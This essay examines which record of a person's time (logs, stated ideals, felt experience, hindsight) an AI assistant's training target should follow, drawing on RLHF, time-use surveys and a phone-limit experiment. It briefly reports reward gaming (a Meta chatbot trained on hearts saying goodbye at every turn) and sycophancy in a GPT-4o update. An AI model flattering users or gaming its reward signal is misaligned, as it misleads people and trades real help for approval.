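# Should AI assistants follow how people spend their time or how they wish they spent it?

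## What does it mean to align an assistant to a person's use of time?

An AI assistant is a program that answers or acts on requests made in ordinary language, and people now use such programs to help plan their days. To align an assistant is to get it to act on what its user wants or values, or on what is good for them. These can differ even in a small decision. For example, Ruth might ask her assistant at eight in the evening what to do with the rest of the night. She is thinking of watching more of a series, calling an old friend, or practising the Spanish she took up in the spring.

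The assistant needs evidence about Ruth to rank the three, and somebody had to decide beforehand which evidence counts. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020), a philosopher at the AI company DeepMind, calls this the normative part of alignment, the question of what a system ought to pursue. The technical part is how to make the system pursue it reliably. Gabriel argues that engineers cannot avoid the normative part by letting a system learn from data, because somebody still has to choose the data. For an evening like Ruth's, there are four obvious records to choose from.

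### Four records of one person's evenings

The easiest evidence to collect is a log, because Ruth adds to it every night without effort. *Actual use of time* means the minutes a person gives to each activity, as a diary or a device records them. Ruth's log shows the series on most nights, Spanish on a few and the friend hardly ever. To treat that log as a guide to her wishes, an assistant's developers must rely on *revealed preference*, the view (which economists also use as a method) that people's choices show what they want.

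But for any stretch of behaviour, many different goals would make that behaviour the best choice. Gabriel cites this problem, which the computer scientists Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell named degeneracy. Ruth's log would look the same whether she loves the series, is too tired at eight to study verbs, or assumes that her friend is busy putting children to bed. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) similarly notes that a click on a link need not benefit the person who clicks or reflect their values.

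Ruth's *stated ideal* is how she says she would like to spend her time when somebody asks her apart from the moment of choice. On a Sunday afternoon she puts Spanish first, the friend second and the series last. A stated ideal differs from an instruction, because at eight on Monday she may well tell the assistant to put on the series without taking back what she said on Sunday. It also differs from what Gabriel calls an informed preference, which is what a person would want if she were rational and knew the facts. Ruth may have the facts wrong, perhaps because she has never noticed how little she enjoys the exercises.

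*Experienced utility* is how good or bad an activity feels while it goes on, added up over its duration. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, took the idea from the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who used "utility" for pleasure and pain. They contrast it with decision utility, the weight an outcome carries in a person's choices, which is what most economists now mean by "utility". Their example is a patient with profound amnesia who owns two toasters. One works normally and the other shocks him whenever he takes out the toast. By the next morning he has forgotten the shock, so he is indifferent between them. A log of his breakfasts would show no preference, even though one toaster hurts him.

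Kahneman and colleagues also defined how to add up these feelings. If u(t) is how a person feels at moment t, the total for an activity is the integral of u(t) from its beginning to its end, so every moment counts equally. They limited their claim that this total matters to cases where a separate value judgment has already made feelings the relevant standard. Over equal stretches of time, the call has the highest total for Ruth, while the series is pleasant and the Spanish is mostly a slog.

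*Hindsight judgment* is a person's verdict on time already spent, including regret and the sense that it was well spent. In the morning Ruth is gladdest about evenings that included a call, fairly glad about the Spanish, and sorry about the third episode. People seem to leave duration out of such verdicts rather than adding up what they felt over the whole time. Kahneman and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants watched sixteen short film clips, half pleasant and half unpleasant, and moved a knob to report how they felt. Some clips ran for about 45 seconds and others for about two minutes. Participants then ranked the clips by how much each would add to a future viewer's pleasure or discomfort, and a clip's length did not affect its rank.

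Faulty memory explains only part of the difference. Ruth's judgment also counts results, which a sum of how each moment felt leaves out. She can remember accurately that learning Spanish was dull and still be glad she did it, because she can now follow what her neighbours are saying.

The log points to the series and the stated ideal points to Spanish, while feeling and hindsight both point to the call. If the friend does not pick up, feeling points to the series and hindsight to Spanish, so those two records also differ. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) describes preferences as layered across time horizons and finds it unclear which layer should have authority. More data about Ruth will not settle whether a considered wish outranks a choice, which is a question for moral philosophy.

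### How feedback becomes a training target

An assistant's habits, such as suggesting the call, come from its training, not from instructions a developer wrote. Developers first train a language model on a very large body of text, then usually on examples of good answers. They then use *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, which has three steps.

1. Developers collect feedback. Typically people see two responses to the same request and pick the better one, though a tap on a thumbs-up button will also do.
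2. They train a second model, the reward model, to predict that feedback for responses nobody has rated. The reason is mostly practical, as *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains: human ratings cost money, and a reward model reduces the need for them.
3. The assistant writes responses, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the assistant so that high-scoring responses become more likely.

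For pairs of responses, the second step usually uses a formula called the Bradley–Terry model. If the reward model gives responses A and B the scores r(A) and r(B), the predicted probability that a person prefers A is 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). Equal scores mean even odds, and a wider gap means a more confident prediction. Training adjusts the scores to make people's recorded choices as probable as possible. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the outcome as a learned objective, a single quantity to maximize that is derived from the comparisons.

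That quantity is the *training target*, which training rewards a model for increasing. Whatever developers collect becomes the target. If they record whether users start the activity that the assistant suggested, Ruth's assistant will learn to suggest the series, because that is what she starts. If they ask users on Sundays which suggestions fit the life they want, it will learn to suggest Spanish. If they collected mood ratings during the activity, or verdicts the next morning, it would learn to suggest the call. The three steps are the same in every case. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) makes the more general point that a reward can stand for revealed preferences, informed preferences or well-being, depending on how it is learned.

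Companies switch from one record to another. Netflix first based its film recommendations on customers' DVD ratings, which are statements of preference. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (2022) recounts that Netflix later found behaviour more useful for its business. It moved to *engagement*, meaning observed interaction with a product, such as clicks, minutes and return visits, and eventually to whether subscribers stayed.

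An experiment at Meta shows how literally a model can follow its target. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict whether users of Meta's chatbot would give a response a "Love" reaction, which they did for roughly one message in a thousand. The team then trained versions of the assistant that gave this prediction different weights alongside separate rewards for helpfulness and safety, and tested them on live users. The version with the heaviest weight received 28 percent more "Love" reactions than the baseline.

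The model trained on hearts also said goodbye more often, with the share of its responses containing "bye" rising from 0.7 to 2.8 percent. In some conversations it said goodbye at every turn. Users tend to give hearts at the end of a pleasant chat, so the training rewarded farewells. Hearts increased, but helpfulness fell by about 16 percent.

Han and colleagues chose hearts as a workable stand-in for satisfaction, without claiming that hearts measure it. They did so partly because people who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to be active in the second week. This made the choice sensible, but the training procedure used only the hearts, not the reasons for choosing them.

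Commercial assistants learn from several signals at once, so their behaviour also depends on how those signals are combined. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a case in which the combination went wrong. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and among other changes added a reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new model flattered people and validated their doubts and anger. OpenAI concluded that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting such behaviour, and began to withdraw the update within days. Small tests before the release had gone well because users liked the model.

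### Carrying out, advising and filling the calendar

The target matters more when the assistant has more to decide. If Ruth says "play the next episode", she has already chosen, and the target affects little except perhaps whether the assistant stops after that episode or continues to the next. Obedience can still go wrong when an instruction doesn't match what the person wants, as in Gabriel's example of King Midas, who asked for everything he touched to turn to gold and got exactly that. Ruth, though, has described what she wants well enough for the assistant to follow her request.

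At eight, though, Ruth asked for advice, so the target now affects which option the assistant lists first, how warmly it describes that option, and whether it mentions the friend at all. She can still judge the suggestion against her own sense of the evening and say no. As long as she really does that, a poorly chosen target does limited damage.

If an assistant fills her calendar without asking, she has a weaker veto, because she has to notice the entry and remove it, possibly after the assistant has already messaged the friend. Unwanted entries can easily stay on a calendar, as when a pointless weekly meeting runs for a year.

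If Ruth goes along with the calendar, her log also fills up with the assistant's choices, and developers who train on that log will count them as hers. *Constructive Alignment* warns about this kind of loop. People form their preferences partly through interacting with a system, so the fact that a system satisfies Ruth's expressed preferences doesn't show whether it respects her or has shaped what she wants.

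Gabriel notes in a footnote that a system functions more as a tool when a person directs it continuously, and needs a more robust capacity to make its own moral decisions when such direction is unlikely. Even planning an ordinary weeknight involves a moral decision, because the calendar will reflect somebody's standard for a good evening.

Products are moving in this direction. *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent* (Colville, 2026) lists half a dozen personal agents, including Meta's Muse and OpenAI's dots, and calls agentic AI a mass-market consumer product. *Meet OpenAI's "dots"* (Fried, 2026), published at the launch in September, reports that users give a dot a goal and set limits on what it may do alone. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, from December 2026, promises assistants that "find ways to help before you ask". Its household examples include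 catching an unexpected rise in an internet bill, and spotting a scheduling conflict at a volunteer event and helping to rearrange the shifts. These errands have fairly clear right answers, unlike the question of how someone should spend a free evening.

The companies' main safeguard is permission. OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT*, about a related product for workplaces, says users can require an agent to ask before it adds a calendar event. The range of things an assistant may do without asking also tends to grow with use. According to 男子ハック's *ChatGPTの常駐型AI「dots」、Plus会員へ世界展開* (2026), a Japanese news report, OpenAI has made dots ask for confirmation less often during work the user has already allowed, though they still ask before important steps such as sending an email. These controls govern whether an assistant may act, but they don't change the standard by which it picked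 Spanish for Tuesday.

### Why time is a special case

People can earn or borrow more money to buy a novel that an assistant recommends, but they can't add hours to an evening. If someone is free from eight o'clock until bed, each hour they spend on the assistant's suggestion is an hour they can't spend on something else.

This means that the value of a recommendation to Ruth is always v(a) − v(b), where v(a) is the value of the activity the assistant suggests, by whichever of the four records one prefers, and v(b) is the value of what she would otherwise have done. An hour of the series may benefit her slightly if it replaces idle scrolling, but by three of the four records it leaves her worse off if it replaces the call, even though the series is just as good in both cases.

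Ordinary feedback misses what a person didn't do. People give hearts and ratings to things that happened, so nobody rates the call that Ruth didn't make to her friend. If training rewards an assistant for pleasant evenings, it could get good ratings every night she spends watching a series, even as the friendship lapses.

Because the day has a fixed number of hours, a stated ideal also has to be an allocation of them. If Ruth says in a survey how much time she would like for Spanish, friends, exercise and reading, each separately, and never has to add up her answers, the total can easily exceed the hours in a day. An assistant cannot plan from those answers because they don't show what she would give up.

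Doing two things at once loosens the constraint somewhat, which is why time-use researchers distinguish a main activity from a side activity. Ruth could call her friend while she cooks, or watch the series in Spanish. But few pairs of activities combine so well. For example, she cannot do the exercises while holding a conversation.

The activity that loses time may not be one Ruth listed. Free time is what remains after work, the household, and necessities such as sleep, so an activity that takes more than her free evening has to take the extra time from one of those. When the activity is watching a series, the time usually comes from sleep. An assistant that compares only the three things Ruth mentioned will leave out the lost sleep, whichever record it learned from.

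## How far does people's time differ from what they say they want, and why?

Ruth is an invented example, including the difference between her log and her Sunday wishes. To find out how common such differences are, researchers need to know how much time real people spend on an activity and how much they would like to spend on it. But people misremember how they spend their time, and their answers about what they would like depend heavily on how the question is worded.

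### How time diaries work

The quickest way to measure how people actually spend their time is to ask them how many hours they usually spend on something. Few people could add up the hours in a real working week in under ten seconds, but according to *Measuring the complexity of hours at work* (2002), Americans appear to answer the standard question about their working week that quickly, perhaps because some of them give a conventional figure such as 40 hours.

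A time diary replaces the estimate with an account of one day. Interviewers for the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey* (2026), which covers 2025, telephoned about 6,100 people aged 15 or over and went through the previous day in order with each person, from 4 a.m. to 4 a.m. People said how long each activity lasted and, for most activities, where they were and who was with them. The bureau assigns each person a day of the week beforehand, so people can't pick a day that went well.

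*Is the workweek really overestimated?* (Frazis and Stewart, 2014) gives two reasons why researchers trust diaries more than estimates. A person has to remember only one day, and the activities have to add up to 24 hours. Ruth could easily tell a pollster that she spends an hour a day on Spanish, but in a diary she would have to record when she studied.

Frazis and Stewart compared people's time diaries with their own estimates of their work hours. When interviewers asked about a usual week, the estimates were 2.0 to 3.7 hours too high on average, depending on the survey. When interviewers asked about last week, after going through any time off and overtime, the average estimate was within an hour of the diaries. An assistant that has to ask Ruth how she spends her evenings should therefore ask about last night or last week.

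Frazis and Stewart were correcting *Work Hours* (2011), in which John Robinson and three colleagues had concluded that people overestimate their hours in answer to all such questions. In one part of that article's main table, the average for all workers was lower than both the men's average and the women's, which is impossible. Both teams found that people who report the longest weeks overestimate the most. Frazis and Stewart warned that this doesn't show that people who really work long hours exaggerate more, because anyone who exaggerates is more likely to report a long week.

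Diaries miss things too. Interviewers in the American survey record only a person's main activity, except that they also ask about childcare done at the same time. The childcare figures show how much a record of main activities can leave out. Adults living with a child under 13 spent 5.1 hours a day with a child in their care while mainly doing something else. Each person also describes only one day, so the survey is good for averages but can't show whether that day was typical for that person. On average, television took 2.6 of the 5.2 hours of daily leisure in 2025, and socializing took 35 minutes.

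Other methods follow people more closely. *Work Hours* describes studies in which a beeper prompted people at random moments to report what they were doing. In another study it describes, observers shadowed participants and recorded their activity every ten seconds. A phone can now record activity in almost as much detail for months, but only activity on the phone.

### Surveys that ask for the ideal

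Surveys of how people would like to spend their time vary more than diaries do. For *No Time for R&R*, Gallup telephoned 1,011 American adults in December 2003 and asked whether they spent too much time, too little or about the right amount on each of 11 activities. Respondents did not have to make their answers fit into a 24-hour day. Majorities said they spent too little time on exercise, hobbies and reading. Among people with jobs, 41 percent said they spent too much time working, and television ranked second to work among the activities people said they did too much.

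The ACT Government's *Quality of time* uses a scale with the same weakness to track how people in Canberra feel about their use of time. University of Canberra researchers ask residents whether they do activities such as sleeping, exercising, paid work and seeing friends less than they wish, as much as they wish, or more than they wish. The closer their answers are to "as much as I wish", the higher they score.

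Between 2022 and 2024, the share of Canberrans with a high score fell from 27.6 to 18.2 percent and the share with a low score fell from 52.3 to 42.7 percent, while the share in the middle nearly doubled. Whether their time got better or worse depends on whether one looks at the high scores or the low ones. The published scores also don't show how many minutes anyone wanted to move from one activity to another.

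*Differential Associations Between Individual Time Poverty and Smoking Behavior* (Kaki and Hashimoto, 2025) uses answers that 2,500 adults aged 25 to 50 gave in a 2012 survey in Tokyo. They reported how many minutes they had spent on each of twelve activities, from commuting to sleep, on an average weekday over the past month. They then did the same for their ideal day, "even if it was considered infeasible". Each day's total had to be between 20 and 24 hours, so anyone who wanted more leisure had to take most of it from another activity.

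These forms, which the paper calls diaries, asked for an average over a month, so respondents had to guess, just as they would if asked about a usual week. The sample may also lack some of the busiest people, because the researchers dropped nearly one in six respondents, mostly for leaving parts of the schedule blank.

Kaki and Hashimoto report that 16.5 percent of participants were "time-poor", but this figure doesn't show how far people in Tokyo are from having the amount of leisure they want. They subtracted each person's ideal leisure from their actual leisure and set the cutoff for time poverty one standard deviation below the average result. In any bell-shaped distribution, about 16 percent of people fall below that cutoff, whatever the typical shortfall. If everyone in Tokyo gained two hours of leisure, the cutoff would rise by two hours and the rate would still be 16.5 percent. The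 measure can identify people whose shortfall is large compared with other people's, which was its purpose in a study of smoking.

The clearest figures concern paid work. Since 1985, a large German household survey has asked people how many hours they would want to work if they could choose, "taking into account that your income would change according to the number of hours". *Should Friday be the New Saturday?* (Jarosch, Pilossoph and Swaminathan, 2025) analysed the answers of 8,388 full-time workers in 2019. Their usual working week averaged 42.7 hours, and on average they wanted to work 37.5. More than two-thirds wanted fewer hours, nearly a quarter wanted no change, and under a tenth wanted more. People working 50 hours or more wanted to work at least ten fewer.

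British workers gave similar answers, but a much larger share of Americans wanted to work more. This is surprising because many American workers in the Gallup poll said they spent too much time on the job. The surveys come from different years, but their wording probably explains some of the difference. Gallup didn't mention pay, and fewer people will want a shorter week if it means a smaller paycheque.

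### Why the gap exists

A gap between actual and ideal time can have several causes, and an assistant that picks the wrong one will give bad advice.

Many people aren't free to spend their time as they like. Jarosch and colleagues note that few workers can choose their hours, because their jobs set them. Small children also take up time. In the American diaries, employed adults living with a child under six had 3.2 hours of leisure a day, compared with 4.5 hours for those with no children at home. Kaki and Hashimoto assume that all gaps arise from such constraints, treating the ideal day as what a person prefers and the actual day as what outside demands allow. This makes sense for a single mother with a toddler, but not for Ruth, who is free from eight o'clock and watches the series anyway.

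An assistant can do only a little to give people more control over their time. It might combine errands or find a cheaper childminder, but shorter working hours usually require an employer's agreement or a change in the law. Jarosch and colleagues estimate that a 37-hour cap on the German working week would raise welfare by 0.6 to 1.2 percent of GDP, before accounting for lower tax revenue and lower returns to capital. An assistant can still avoid mistaking a constraint for a preference. For example, a nurse's log may show no family dinners because she works nights, even if she wants them.

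Ruth's trouble looks more like a *self-control problem*, a predictable failure to follow one's own earlier plan when the moment comes. Such gaps should persist even where people have a good deal of freedom. In *The Relationship Between Psychological Detachment and Employee Well-Being*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2018) looked for them among 390 academics at 19 Chinese universities, who largely decide how to divide their working time. On a Monday, the academics reported how far they had switched off from work over the weekend. On the Friday, they reported how much time they had spent on research, teaching and other duties, and how much they would have preferred to spend.

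Those who hadn't switched off over the weekend tended to spend less time than they wanted on research and more than they wanted on teaching. Wang and colleagues conclude that a weekend without rest uses up the capacity for self-control, which research needs more of than teaching does. But they inferred this from answers about the weekend and didn't measure that capacity. A heavy teaching load could also prevent people from resting at the weekend and leave them less time for research during the week, in which case the problem would be a lack of freedom rather than self-control.

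An assistant is well placed to help with self-control because it can keep track of Sunday's plan until Monday evening. *Putting Off Balance for Later* (2021) suggests that planning well ahead can help people balance their time if something makes sure they follow the plan.

People can also be wrong about where their time goes. Someone who works 41 hours a week but thinks she works 44 will overestimate how much a 40-hour week would change her life. This may affect the German result, because the survey compares desired hours with usual hours. If Germans overstate their usual hours as much as Americans do, two to four of the five excess hours may not exist, unless people overstate the hours they want by a similar amount. Wrong beliefs are the easiest cause for an assistant to act on, because it can show people a log of their time.

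Finally, some people may give answers that make them look good. In the Gallup poll, 53 percent of those who said they had enough time for what they wanted in life still said they exercised too little, and 46 percent said they read too little. They may lack willpower, or they may give these answers because exercise and reading are respectable things to want. Kaki and Hashimoto note that diaries resist this distortion fairly well. Answers about an ideal day are more easily distorted, because there are no actual events for them to match.

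An assistant shouldn't try to close this kind of gap, because the person doesn't want what she says she wants. It can try to detect one by asking about trade-offs (would she give up the series for the gym?) and by noticing whether she will sacrifice anything or put up with any inconvenience for her ideal.

### An experiment with phone limits

Social media is a good subject for a test of self-control, because few people have to use it for work or childcare. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) summarizes for policymakers an experiment that the three economists ran in 2020. Their 2021 research paper of the same name contains the full method.

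The researchers recruited about 2,000 American adults through Facebook and Instagram advertisements that didn't mention phone use. Participants installed an app on their Android phones that recorded every five seconds which program was on the screen. The researchers focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which together took up 153 minutes of the average participant's day.

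At the start of the study, participants said whether they had used their smartphones too much, too little or the right amount over the past three weeks, and by what percentage they would ideally have changed their use. About 42 percent wanted no change, so by their own account they were already using their phones as much as they wanted to. About 40 percent wanted to cut their use by more than 20 percent, and hardly anyone wanted to use their phone more.

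The researchers let a random 60 percent of participants set daily time limits for each app. When someone reached a limit, the phone blocked the app for the rest of the day, though most participants could get more time, in many cases only after a wait. New limits took effect the next day, so people chose them before the temptation arose. This is a *commitment device*, a limit people place in advance on their own later choices. Participants didn't have to set limits and weren't paid to, but 89 percent of those offered the feature set limits low enough to restrict their use. Over twelve weeks, the group offered the feature used the six apps for 22 minutes a day less than the control group, or 16 percent less.

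The researchers also measured how much people valued the limits. Participants made a series of choices between keeping the limits for three more weeks and losing them in return for a sum of money, which ranged from $20 down to slightly below zero. The amount at which a participant switched from taking the money to keeping the limits showed how much she valued them. A few randomly chosen participants received what they had picked, which gave everyone a reason to answer honestly. On average, participants valued the limits at $4.20. People who expected to stick to their plans without help would have no reason to give up money for limits on their own phones.

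Participants probably didn't set limits just to please the researchers, since 78 percent still had binding limits in the last three weeks of the experiment, well after the final survey. Those who had said they wanted to cut down, and those who valued the limits more highly, also tended to set tighter ones. Both findings suggest that participants meant what they said about how they wanted to spend their time.

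Wrong beliefs seem to have played a smaller part. The control group underestimated their use over the following three weeks by about 6 minutes a day, or 4 percent, even though the researchers had just told them their recent average and paid for accurate predictions. They could also check their screen time in the app at any time, and their use stayed fairly steady. The experiment had no group without this information, so it can't isolate the information's effect. Still, an assistant that only shows people a log of their time probably won't change how they spend it by much.

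Participants spent about 12 of the 22 minutes they saved on other phone apps, on which they had been less likely to set limits. If Ruth's assistant stops the series at nine and she spends the next hour on a game, she has kept to her limit but is no closer to the evening she said she wanted.

### From 22 minutes to 48

Allcott and colleagues estimate that people would spend 48 fewer minutes a day on the six apps, a 31 percent drop, if they had no self-control problems. This is twice the reduction from the limits, and the difference comes from habit. Using an app today makes a person want it more tomorrow, so temptation that increases use today also increases it later.

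To measure habit, the researchers spent three weeks paying a different random group $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use. Use fell by 56 minutes a day during those weeks. It was still 19 minutes a day lower than in the control group over the next three weeks, and 12 minutes lower over the three weeks after that.

In the model, habit is a stock, s, that past use builds up. If x is a person's daily use in one three-week period, the stock in the next period is ρ(s + x), where ρ is the fraction that survives from one period to the next. Each unit of stock raises daily use by λ, so cutting a minute in one period cuts λρ minutes from the next. In the payment group, λρ is 19 divided by 56, or about 0.34. The slower decline that followed, from 19 to 12 minutes, lets the researchers estimate ρ and λ separately, at about 0.299 and 1.15.

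Allcott and colleagues assume that the limits removed temptation entirely, so they take the fall in use during the first three weeks of limits, 24.3 minutes a day, as temptation's direct effect.

They then calculate where use would settle in the long run. If daily use stays at x, the habit stock settles at ρx/(1 − ρ). Each minute of lasting reduction weakens the habit enough to remove another λρ/(1 − ρ), or about 0.49, minutes. That further reduction removes about 0.24 minutes more, and so on. A 24.3-minute reduction therefore grows to 24.3/(1 − 0.49), or about 48 minutes, which is 31 percent of the original 153.

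The same model can be used to express temptation as a price. A charge of $2.50 an hour reduced use by 56 minutes, so a charge of about $1.09 an hour would reduce it by the 24 minutes people would have chosen to cut if they had decided in advance. For most people, then, the temptation to use these apps is weak but constant.

Nobody observed the second half of the 48 minutes, which depends on the model's assumption about habit. If that assumption were right, the effect of the limits should have grown over the twelve weeks as people's habits weakened, but it shrank slightly, to 19 minutes in the last week. Allcott and colleagues note this and suggest that people may have lost some motivation to keep their limits, or that habits respond differently to limits than to prices.

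Other parts of the calculation are cautious. The limits surely left some temptation in place, since people could often get around them, and most of the alternative assumptions the researchers tried produced figures larger than 48. Unlike the 22 minutes, which was measured, the 48 is a reasonable estimate that depends on how habits develop over a longer period than anyone observed.

The average also hides large differences between people. In the model, self-control problems account for less than 10 minutes a day for 22 percent of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13 percent. An assistant that nagged everyone about 48 minutes would annoy many people without this problem and do too little for those with a serious one.

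The sample also has limits. Participants were recruited through Facebook and Instagram advertisements in the first months of the pandemic, when most of them had more free time than usual. Short videos have since become a much larger part of social media. Weighting the sample to resemble the American population raised the estimate.

### What people gained

People felt slightly better at most once they stopped using these apps, although one might expect a much larger improvement if they had been using them against their own wishes. Well-being rose by 0.09 standard deviations in the group that received payments and by 0.04 in the group with limits, and the second figure is too small to distinguish from chance. The improvement came mainly from better concentration and less distraction. Neither group reported a significant change in happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety or depression.

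Experiments in which people gave up a platform altogether found effects of about the same size. Allcott and colleagues cite an earlier study of theirs in which four weeks without Facebook raised well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, and another in which five further weeks without Facebook or Instagram raised it by about 0.05. They calculate that 0.09 is 25 to 40 percent of the effect of psychological treatments such as self-help therapy. That is a modest benefit from three or four weeks of using an app less, and far smaller than some critics of social media promise.

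The experiment did bring people's phone use closer to their ideals. The further reduction that participants said they wanted shrank by about 9 percentage points in the payment group and 5 in the group with limits. But how they felt changed little, at least as they described the past three weeks as a whole. An assistant trained on stated ideals would learn from these results to offer limits, but training it on reports of happiness would give it hardly any reason to.

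The loss from overuse is also modest in money terms. Allcott and colleagues put it at $4.62 per person over three weeks, close to the $4.20 at which participants valued the limits. It is small because people hardly care either way about the extra minutes. Across all American users, the loss comes to about $20 billion a year. But the researchers cite estimates that a single platform can be worth between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year to its American users, so people can overuse a platform and still benefit from it on balance.

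Allcott and colleagues distinguish between features that entertain people so well that they would gladly allow themselves more time and features that make them want to restrict their future use. Both increase the time people spend, which is a problem for any system that learns from engagement. Telling them apart requires knowing how much time people would choose in advance.

### Limits that people will keep

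Before the experiment, only about 5 percent of participants said they used an app to limit their phone use. Take-up of the experiment's limits later reached 89 percent, probably in large part because of how the researchers introduced them. They asked people in a survey how much time they wanted to spend on each app, then encouraged them to set exactly those limits. Allcott and colleagues expect that merely offering the tool would have had a smaller effect. Limits that people have to find in their phone's settings may therefore work less well, but an assistant could easily ask the same question and give the same encouragement.

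It is harder to decide how strict the limits should be. If Ruth can't lift a limit, it will stop her on the night her sister calls to discuss the final episode, and she may give up on limits altogether. If she can lift it with one tap, as she can with the tools built into most phones, it will hardly restrain her. Participants in the experiment faced the same problem. Their limits would have cut their earlier phone use by 53 minutes a day if they had kept to them strictly, but they often postponed them.

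A short delay may be a good compromise. Allcott and colleagues randomly varied whether people could exceed a time limit at once, after a wait of two, five or twenty minutes, or not at all. The reasoning behind a delay is that temptation fades quickly, so someone deciding at nine o'clock whether to watch an episode at five past will choose more like she would have well in advance. If she still wants to watch after the wait, she probably has a reason to.

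Commitment devices help only people who ask for them, and participants in the experiment underestimated their own temptation by about a quarter. An assistant could reach more of the people who don't ask by suggesting a limit, but it would also be suggesting limits to the 42 percent who were content with their phone use.

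## How is the quality of an hour measured?

Participants in the phone experiment had to sum up three weeks in a few answers about how they had felt, so their answers can't show which hours were good. To find out whether an hour of the series feels better to Ruth than an hour of Spanish, a researcher needs ratings of each hour and a defensible way to add them together.

### Adding up moments

Many economists dropped the idea of measuring pleasure because they thought nobody could observe it. Kahneman and colleagues reply that loudness is just as private, and psychologists measure it routinely. People's ratings of how loud a noise is rise with its physical intensity in much the same way from person to person. So do their ratings of how pleasant a sugar solution tastes and how much an electric shock hurts.

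Adding up the ratings requires further assumptions. One is that time in which a person feels neither good nor bad leaves the total unchanged. This gives the scale a zero, which Kahneman and colleagues think people can recognise, much as they can tell when water feels neither hot nor cold. They also assume that feeling better at any moment never lowers the total. Their most demanding assumption is separability, which means that if one stretch of time is better than another, it stays better whatever comes before or after it.

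From these three assumptions they prove that the total must take the form

∫ v(u(t)) dt

where u(t) is again the feeling at moment t, and v is a function that never falls as u rises and equals zero at the neutral point. The function is there because a rating of 4 may not be twice as good as a rating of 2. If a one-point step means the same amount of feeling everywhere on the scale, v drops out, which leaves the plain integral of u(t). Either way, order makes no difference, so a bad hour followed by a good one comes to the same total as a good hour followed by a bad one.

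Activities are plainly not separable, because the value of one depends on what else the person does that day. Kahneman and colleagues give the example that a strenuous walk may make for a better afternoon than a book after a morning at a computer, but not after a morning of tennis. They therefore add up feelings instead of activities. Someone tired from tennis will rate the walk lower that afternoon, so the rating already includes the morning's effect. For an assistant, this means that Spanish has no fixed value. It may be worth more to Ruth after a quiet day than after a day of meetings.

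*Back to Kahneman* questions how often real stretches of life meet the conditions, which are that the ratings capture everything relevant about each moment and that each stretch is fully independent of the others it is added to. Ruth's Spanish is a hard case because much of what she gets from it arrives months later. A lifelong record would include that benefit, but nobody has one, and the usual survey stops at the end of the day.

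### Asking about yesterday

The most direct way to collect the ratings is *experience sampling*, which adds questions about feelings to the beeper prompts used in some time-use research. People hardly need to remember anything. But the method is expensive, and Knabe, Rätzel and colleagues (2009) add in *Dissatisfied with Life, but Having a Good Day* that the prompts interrupt the experience and that people miss many of them, perhaps not at random. For example, Ruth is unlikely to answer a prompt during a good phone call.

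Daniel Kahneman, the economist Alan Krueger and three colleagues proposed a cheaper substitute in *A survey method for characterizing daily life experience* (2004). In their Day Reconstruction Method, people divide the previous day into episodes and rate how they felt during each one.

1. Participants write a diary of the previous day as a series of episodes, such as breakfast or the drive to work, and note when each began and ended. In the standard procedure, which *As cold as a fish?* describes, they know that they won't have to show this diary to anyone.
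2. They go back through the episodes and answer questions about each, including what they were doing and with whom.
3. For every episode they rate how strongly they felt each of a list of emotions, for example happy, relaxed, stressed or angry.
4. The researchers combine the ratings, giving each episode a weight in proportion to its length.

People complete the diary before they know they will be asked about their feelings, because otherwise they might build it around the episodes they felt strongly about. Recalling the details of an episode is also meant to help them remember how they felt during it, whereas a general question would tend to produce a general impression. The full questionnaire is long, at 45 to 75 minutes, but it records both how people actually spent a day and how they felt during it.

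### Scoring a day

Researchers mostly use two scores. An episode's *net affect* is the average of its positive ratings minus the average of its negative ones. For the day as a whole, the formula is

net affect = Σ hⱼAⱼ

where Aⱼ is the net affect of episode j and hⱼ is that episode's share of the person's waking time. Since the shares add up to one, this is an average and not a total. It corresponds to what Kahneman (1999), in *Objective happiness*, calls objective happiness, the average of momentary utility over a period.

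The *U-index* (U for unpleasant) is the share of time spent in episodes whose strongest feeling was negative. Kahneman explained the reasoning to the Association for Psychological Science in *Steps Toward a Science of Well-Being*: a person doesn't have to be tense, depressed and angry to have a lousy time, because "just one of those is enough."

Suppose Ruth rates ten hours of a Monday on four feelings, from 0 to 6.

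| Episode | Hours | Happy | Relaxed | Stressed | Frustrated | Net affect | Strongest feeling negative? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work, morning | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 | No |
| Work, afternoon | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| Dinner | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 | No |
| Spanish | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 | Yes |
| The series | 2 | 3 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 4 | No |

Multiplying each net affect by its hours gives 6 + 3 + 3 + 0 + 8 = 20, and dividing by ten hours gives an average net affect of 2.0. Ruth's U-index is 40 percent, because the afternoon's work and the Spanish take up four of the ten hours.

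An assistant trained to improve either score would tell Ruth to drop the Spanish. Replacing it with a third hour of the series would raise her net affect to 2.4 and lower her U-index to 30 percent. If she instead spent the two hours of television on a call with her friend, at a net affect of 5, the day's net affect would rise to 2.2, but the U-index would stay at 40 percent because neither activity is unpleasant. An assistant trained only to lower the U-index would therefore have no reason to suggest the call.

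Both scores even improve if Ruth gives up an hour's sleep to watch another episode. Her net affect rises to about 2.2 and her U-index falls to about 36 percent. The harm from the lost sleep appears only in the next day's ratings, and only if someone collects them.

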